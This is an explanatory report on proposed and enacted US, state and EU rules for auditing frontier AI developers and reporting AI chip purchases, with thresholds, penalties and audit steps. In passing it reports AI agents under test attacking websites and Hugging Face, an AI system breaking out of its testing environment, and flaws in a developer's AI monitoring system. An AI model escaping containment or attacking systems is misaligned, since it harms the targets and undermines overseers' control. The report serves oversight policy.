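# Mandatory audits of large AI models and reporting of advanced chip purchases

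## What the two requirements are and why they are proposed

Lawmakers and researchers often propose mandatory audits and chip purchase reports for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Under an audit requirement, a company that builds such AI must let independent experts inspect its systems and records and check its safety claims. Under a reporting requirement, the buyers or sellers of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI, must tell a government who has acquired how many. In early December 2026, Illinois was the only US state that legally required audits of the leading AI companies. No US law required general reports of chip purchases, although the federal government had proposed a similar requirement in 2024.

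### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question without a separate program for each. To build one, the developer (the company that trains the model) buys or rents many thousands of AI chips in a data centre, where fast cables link them so that they can work on a single job. Nvidia's data-centre processors, the best known of these chips, cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each in 2023, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk.

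The training run comes next. For weeks or months, the chips process an enormous body of text and other data while a training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. This later training makes the model follow instructions and refuse (most of the time) to help with dangerous requests. The company's own staff can use the model before anyone outside does, and some models are only used internally. Public release, if it happens, is the last step.

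A chip report covers only the start of this sequence, the acquisition of hardware. An audit can cover everything that follows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with more than forty contributors, want auditors to see how a company trains its models, how it divides computing power among projects, what its managers decided about safety and which models it uses only internally. They argue that a model can cause harm even if the developer never offers it to customers. Events in 2026 support this argument. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a series of attacks on business and government websites by AI agents whose hacking ability was being tested. An audit limited to released products would not have covered those tests.

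### FLOP and the legal thresholds

A law that applies only to frontier models has to draw a line somewhere, and legislators have mostly drawn it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total FLOP of a training run measures how much computing went into the model, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it:

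total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster of 100,000 has a peak of 10^20. The 2024 federal proposal would have required a report for a cluster of that size, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). At peak speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they achieve 40 per cent of the peak, the same number of operations takes about 29 days.

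The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which triggers extra duties. US state laws use a threshold of 10^26, ten times as high. The statutory definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by changing the number format. The total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that is below the threshold after its first training run can cross it months later.

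Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, without waiting for tests whose results people may dispute. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability because it bears more directly on risk. They include any model whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. Better training methods widen the gap between the two definitions by letting developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal audits, would require officials to consider such advances when they review its threshold of 10^26 operations. However, it would let them only raise the threshold, although more efficient training would be a reason to lower it.

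Only a handful of models are above the US threshold so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### What an audit is

In an audit, an independent third party uses non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and practices against a standard. The usual comparison is with audits of company accounts, and *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, also makes it. A company draws up its own accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them against a published standard, using invoices, contracts and bank statements that investors never see. The firm then signs an opinion that investors can rely on.

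An evaluation is a smaller thing: a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might measure whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software, or how often it gives useful help to someone asking about a pathogen. In the accounting comparison this is like counting the stock in one warehouse. The auditor needs the count, but nobody could sign off the accounts on the strength of it. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it. They reserve "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing used in training.)

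Audits can also assess two different things about a company. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document stating which risks the company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework and the law. An adequacy assessment judges whether following the framework would reduce risk enough. Accountants make the same distinction when they examine a company's protections against fraud. They can check whether two managers signed every large payment and assess whether requiring two signatures would stop a determined thief.

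Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before every release, whether the model could help with biological weapons. A compliance auditor looks for records showing that the company ran the test each time and acted on the result. An adequacy assessor asks whether the test would detect a dangerous model and whether the company has set its threshold for action in the right place. The main weakness of requiring compliance audits alone is that a developer that promises very little can pass easily. The FRONTIER Act puts an annual "compliance audit" in one section and an "assessment" of adequacy in another. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarizes another federal draft, in which a single private body does both jobs.

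It is much harder to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate than whether it carried them out. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An auditor can use records to check whether a test took place, but not to find the probability of a catastrophe.

### Purchase reports, registries and export licences

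A purchase report is a notice to a government that a stated party has acquired a stated quantity of AI chips. It covers one transaction and goes out of date when the owner resells or moves the chips. A chip registry is a record of who owns which AI chips and where they are, updated at each transfer. The *Asterisk* essay, whose author worked at the AI developer Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, compared it to existing registers of cars, company shares and nuclear material. Manufacturers already put a unique number on each chip, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make the advanced ones, so the author thought tracking them would not be very difficult technically. The author thought it would be harder to get companies and governments to take part.

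Mandatory audits and chip purchase reports are different from export licences, which are government permissions to send particular goods to a particular foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant these licences. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes one licensing process from January 2026, in which BIS would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, and exporters had to certify that their customers had sufficient security procedures. BIS can block a sale by refusing a licence, whereas a reporting requirement only discloses the sale. Export licences also don't cover the chips that American companies buy for data centres at home, which are used for most American frontier models.

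### The problems the requirements address

Audits are proposed because outsiders cannot check what a developer says about safety. A company may report that its new model passed a set of tests, but Brundage and colleagues point out that readers seldom learn the exact test conditions, whether the results hold outside them, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a trusted outsider to read the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

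They also doubt that companies can judge themselves fairly. A company deciding whether its model is safe enough is also racing competitors to sell it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a release early. Some developers invite outside testers, but they negotiate the terms privately and can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. According to the same paper, the British and American government testing institutes found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Those companies agreed to be tested, so the results don't show how well an audit would work on a company that wanted to hide something. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI and would gain business from an audit requirement.

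Chip reporting is meant to show a government who has enough computing power to train a frontier model, which it may not otherwise know. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), BIS wrote that the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to develop them, or had the hardware to do so. Its main argument was that the armed forces and their contractors would want to use these models and would need them to be reliable.

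Records of large chip purchases would also help officials enforce an audit law. An audit requirement that starts at 10^26 FLOP relies on developers to calculate their own compute, and officials can't ask for a figure from a company they don't know about. With the purchase records, they would know which companies to ask and could compare each answer with what the company's hardware was able to do.

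In late 2026, much of the political pressure to track chips came from a separate worry that restricted chips were reaching China through third countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, added to a push in Congress for tighter export rules. A system built to catch smuggling tracks chips that leave the United States, so it would not necessarily reveal an undeclared training run inside the country.

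### The main objections

Supporters of mandatory audits accept the objection about cost more readily than any other. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more as they become more thorough, and think automation will remove only part of the expense. If audits are voluntary, careful companies pay for them while their rivals avoid the expense, which is an argument for making audits mandatory. But a mandatory audit with high fixed costs is hardest on the smallest company that has to buy one, and it could help the few firms already at the frontier keep newcomers out. The thresholds spare small developers for now, but it is less certain that they will still do so when hundreds of models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

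Companies also worry about secrecy. An auditor with deep access sees the trade secrets that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal, and a national list of large chip clusters and their locations would also be a target. Audits can also delay a model's release if they must finish first. If an audit finishes after release, it may describe a model that the company has since changed, and Brundage and colleagues accept that findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

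The most serious doubt about audits is whether auditors can measure what they need to. If their measurements are poor, an audit could certify a dangerous model as safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. AI auditors also don't yet have settled standards to work from, as financial auditors do. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditors sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

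### Where the law stands

Illinois enacted its audit requirement, SB 315, in July 2026, and the first duties under it begin in 2028. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't oblige developers to hire them (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Illinois is the only state to require independent audits of frontier developers, though California also signed a law that September requiring independent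 audits of chatbots' safety for children (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In Congress, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was reworking it and might go ahead without the other, Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December.

The US has moved away from general chip reporting. The 2024 BIS proposal, which covered large computing clusters and not every chip purchase, implemented an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. The remaining efforts are narrower and concern exports. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts chips for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*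 (2026). The same outlet reported that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

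## Which developers must be audited, and against what standard

A law that requires audits has to specify which developers it covers, what standard the auditor applies, how often audits happen, who receives the report, what the penalties are and when the duty begins. These details matter as much as the decision to require audits. A strict standard has no effect on a company below the coverage threshold, and a company can ignore an annual audit requirement if nobody can fine it for doing so.

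Only two American measures would require frontier developers to hire auditors: Illinois's SB 315, which is law, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. California, New York and the European Union require developers to disclose or test for risks but impose no general duty to hire an auditor. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes outside auditors but is voluntary.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based. According to Mondaq, that includes effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

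From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and have an independent third party audit its models' risks and its precautions every year. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary. It must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general if they ask. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that doesn't comply, but members of the public can't sue over a missing audit.

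The standard is the least certain part of the duty. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has no settled standards yet. Unless someone writes them before 2028, two auditors could examine the same company by different methods, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the law.

The framework and audit duties start on the same day, so an auditor hired early in 2028 might have little past conduct to compare with the framework. California already requires developers of this size to publish a framework, which makes this less of a problem.

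### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before the US House of Representatives, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but measures company size differently. It counts both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

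The spending test would cover a start-up that has spent billions but sells very little. If a company had spent $3 billion over three years and earned $100 million, the federal bill would require it to have an audit, but Illinois would not. A company with a big existing business and a modest AI programme could be covered only by the Illinois law, because its revenue could be high enough for Illinois even if its AI spending was below the federal minimum.

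Large developers would need a compliance audit every year. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own framework, explain any important departures from it, and assess the company's internal controls. The duty would begin a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, whichever was later.

To stop companies from passing the audit with an undemanding framework, the bill lists what every framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, how test results affect decisions to release it or use it internally, and how the company protects the model's weights from theft. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these frameworks, so the strictness of the compliance audit would depend mostly on regulations that don't exist yet.

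The frameworks, and therefore the audits, would cover only catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. A developer could pass its audit even if its model discriminated against job applicants.

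Very large developers would need both the compliance audit and a continuing adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses for this work. The IVO would have to judge whether the company's framework and precautions were good enough, and report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that was enough. The company would have to send the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

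Because audit findings can go out of date quickly, an IVO would have seven days to issue a new report after finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. These assessments would also cover models that a company used only internally.

This arrangement has two weak points. Companies would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no organization qualified. The bill also doesn't explicitly require a company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The company would have to describe what it had done or intended to do, and later regulations would determine when corrective action was mandatory.

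### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke the federal audit rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that went without a required auditor could owe about $30 million after a month and $365 million after a year. For a company that only just qualifies as very large, with revenue averaging about $1.7 billion a year, $365 million would be more than a fifth of annual revenue.

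The bill provides a faster remedy for imminent catastrophic risks. If an IVO decided that a model posed one, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The company would usually get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow it.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

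The bill would make this new power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Illinois law does. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing it. These provisions put some pressure on companies to use outside evaluators, but a company can apparently comply by reporting that they had little or no involvement. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

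New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers of the same size. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern auditors and don't require developers to hire one.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois overlap enough that Mondaq recommends a single compliance programme for all three. An auditor hired to meet the Illinois requirement could use much of the material that a developer already prepares for the other two states.

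### External evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its rules on the most capable models regardless of the developer's revenue. For any model presumed to carry systemic risk (one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP), Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can do this testing itself.

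Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to doing their own tests. A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

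This external evaluation falls short of an audit because the evaluator tests what the model can do but doesn't have to check whether the company followed its own procedures. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

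### The White House Accord

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, that did not rule out later regulation. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could drop its outside auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise to the President.

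The administration had taken the same approach to government testing. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026), the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models.

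### How the measures compare

| Measure | Developers covered | Outside check | Who receives the results | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Yearly audit of risks and precautions | Public summary; report to state officials on request | Civil penalties | Law; audits start January 2028 |
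| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 operations; over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yearly compliance audit | Redacted report to the public and officials | $1 million per violation per day | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 operations; over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yearly compliance audit, plus an IVO adequacy report at least every six months | IVO report to the Under Secretary; redacted version to the public | $1 million per violation per day | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
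| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million | None required; developer discloses any outside role | Public | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million | None required | Public and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million | Law; takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Over 10^25 FLOP | External evaluation for companies that sign the code, with exceptions | AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | In force; signing the code is voluntary |
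| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Internal and external auditors | No legal duty | None | Voluntary |

### What one developer would have to do

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earned $600 million last year, and sells access to the model across the United States and Europe.

Illinois would require the developer to publish a framework and have a yearly audit from 2028, provided its revenue in the previous year was still above $500 million. California already requires the framework and a published report on each new frontier model, and New York's similar duties begin in January 2027. Neither state would require it to hire an auditor. In the EU, the model is twenty times the threshold, so the developer must evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must bring in external evaluators only if it has signed the code and neither exception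 applies. The White House Accord applies to the developer only if it signs.

Under the FRONTIER Act, it would not need an IVO if it has never earned more than $600 million in a year, because its revenue over 36 months would be at most $1.8 billion, far below the level for a very large developer. It might still need a compliance audit, depending on whether it has spent $1 billion on AI development in those 36 months.

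The training run alone might not take it that far. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the run needs:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 139 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $280 million. The developer would cross the federal threshold only if its staff, data, experiments and failed runs cost another $720 million over the three years.

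The result changes if the developer buys its chips. At the 2023 prices in the *Asterisk* essay, 100,000 chips would cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. The bill counts spending when the company pays or incurs it, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years, so a purchase of that size for training would probably be enough on its own. Two companies with identical models and revenues could therefore have different audit duties because one rents its hardware and the other buys it.

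### Whether federal law would replace the Illinois audit

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state law by stopping states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to protect laws that states have already passed. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

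If the developer in the example rented its chips and had spent less than $1 billion, the federal bill would not require an audit and would also remove the Illinois requirement. The company would then face no compulsory audit in the United States, although the sponsors present the bill as stronger oversight.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports audits for all frontier developers, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. In a statement on Capitol Releases, it also asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

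Trahan has since changed her approach. On 19 November 2026 she released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

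Under floor preemption, the company in the example would probably still need the Illinois audit, since the federal bill would require nothing comparable of it. The comparison is less clear for a very large developer. Illinois would require one audit a year, while the federal system would require a yearly compliance audit and at least two adequacy reports. To decide whether the Illinois law was more protective, a court or agency would have to choose between comparing the two laws as a whole and comparing them one duty at a time.

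### The argument over compulsion

The sponsors say compulsory audits would give the public a reason to trust powerful models and give companies a single set of national rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the bill would cover only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. Another Republican, Erin Houchin, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

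Some large developers accept compulsory audits. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". It has also supported federally required audits without endorsing the whole FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named third-party auditing as an idea that both large developers and safety advocates already support. A large company also has commercial reasons to accept audits, since a legal duty binds its rivals too and burdens the smaller ones more.

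President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" instead. AP reports that he has resisted anything that might hold back an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February his administration told Utah's senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill covering frontier developers. The bill, which centred on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, failed. Trump also signed an accord that includes external auditors, so he seems to object to legal compulsion more than to auditing itself.

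Other critics think the federal proposals are too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that when Trahan and Obernolte released a draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing its three-year freeze on state AI laws. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who signed it, was still objecting in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The version introduced in July covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its preemption clause has no expiry date.

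Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, this review would take place before release, but it would concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons and wouldn't examine how the company is run in general.

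The technology industry mainly objects to having to follow different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. Broadband Breakfast reports that his association estimates overriding state rules would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on its own assumptions.

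This argument is weak against the Illinois audit in particular. No other state requires frontier developers to get an audit, so there are no conflicting audit rules yet, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to pay for one. The argument would be stronger if several states adopted different audit standards, because a developer might then need several audits of the same model.

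### The FRONTIER Act's prospects

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December, he had not agreed to Trahan's changes.

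The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain. AP found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain, or on whether it should override state laws. If Congress passes nothing and no court intervenes, the Illinois audits will begin in January 2028.

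## The steps of a detailed audit, from scope to report

Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits from 2028 but doesn't set out the auditor's work step by step. Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of the steps, which they adapt from other kinds of auditing. Outside reviewers have already tried some of these steps inside several frontier developers.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

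An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe several ways of making it. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor who examines only the best-known model may miss the most dangerous one. Engineers can also change what a model does without touching its weights, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes long chains of actions. And a company may guard its public service well but its weights badly, so that a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any of the company's filters.

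Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to look at three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company divides it up, and how the company makes decisions and handles incidents. An auditor with a fixed budget must then examine each part less thoroughly. They accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, provided that the auditor explains how it fits into the company's wider risks.

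### Terms of engagement

The audit starts with a contract that sets its scope and each side's responsibilities. The auditor needs to be free to choose its methods and to widen the scope if it finds something unexpected. Otherwise the company could steer the audit towards areas where it expects to do well.

Audit terms varied a lot in 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees could speak freely to the researchers except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but it can't block publication. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the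 redactions were justified.

OpenAI had offered less in a pilot that summer. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed something important.

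### The list of claims to check

The auditor then lists the claims and standards to check, drawing on the company's safety framework, its public statements and the law. Many of these are too general to test directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how to break them down. Suppose a company promises that, after releasing a model, it will maintain an accurate safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe). The auditor looks for specific actions that would achieve this, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case or holding a meeting about it after each release. The auditor can then mark each action as done or not done, and test a random selection.

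Two reviewers could read the promise differently if they graded it in its original wording, although that would be cheaper. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies, found commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks, but some still lacked numerical thresholds or didn't make clear who had the authority to decide. When a promise is this unclear, an auditor should report that it can't determine whether the company complied, and say what the company would need to clarify.

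### Requests for evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers, which describe how the company is supposed to work.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, written procedures and approval emails.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, internal messages and observation of people at work.
- **Technical:** test results, system logs and the models themselves.

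An auditor learns most by comparing different kinds of evidence. An organisation chart may name the person who can stop a release, approval emails show whether anyone asked that person, and system logs show when the model went live. With only structural evidence, such as the chart, the auditor can confirm that a policy exists but has little idea whether anyone follows it.

Some of this material may come from the company's own internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a team that reports directly to the board, which would give it some independence from the managers it checks. Brundage and colleagues don't consider such teams independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, but an outside auditor could save time by using the teams' files.

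### Testing the model and repeating the developer's tests

The auditor tests the models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. It also checks the tests the developer has already run. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists three ways to do this: repeat the tests, review the methods, or judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the developer's conclusion.

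If an auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and gets very different scores, the company may have made a mistake, tested another version of the model, or reported only its best attempt. Even if the scores match, the auditor needs to review the method, because repeating a test whose questions were too easy will reproduce the same misleading result. The auditor also has to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

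### Decisions, incidents and interviews

Release checklists and records of decisions show what managers knew when they approved a model. Dates are especially useful because a test report written after the release can't have informed the decision. Incident records show how the safeguards performed outside a test. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts of what the AI did, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

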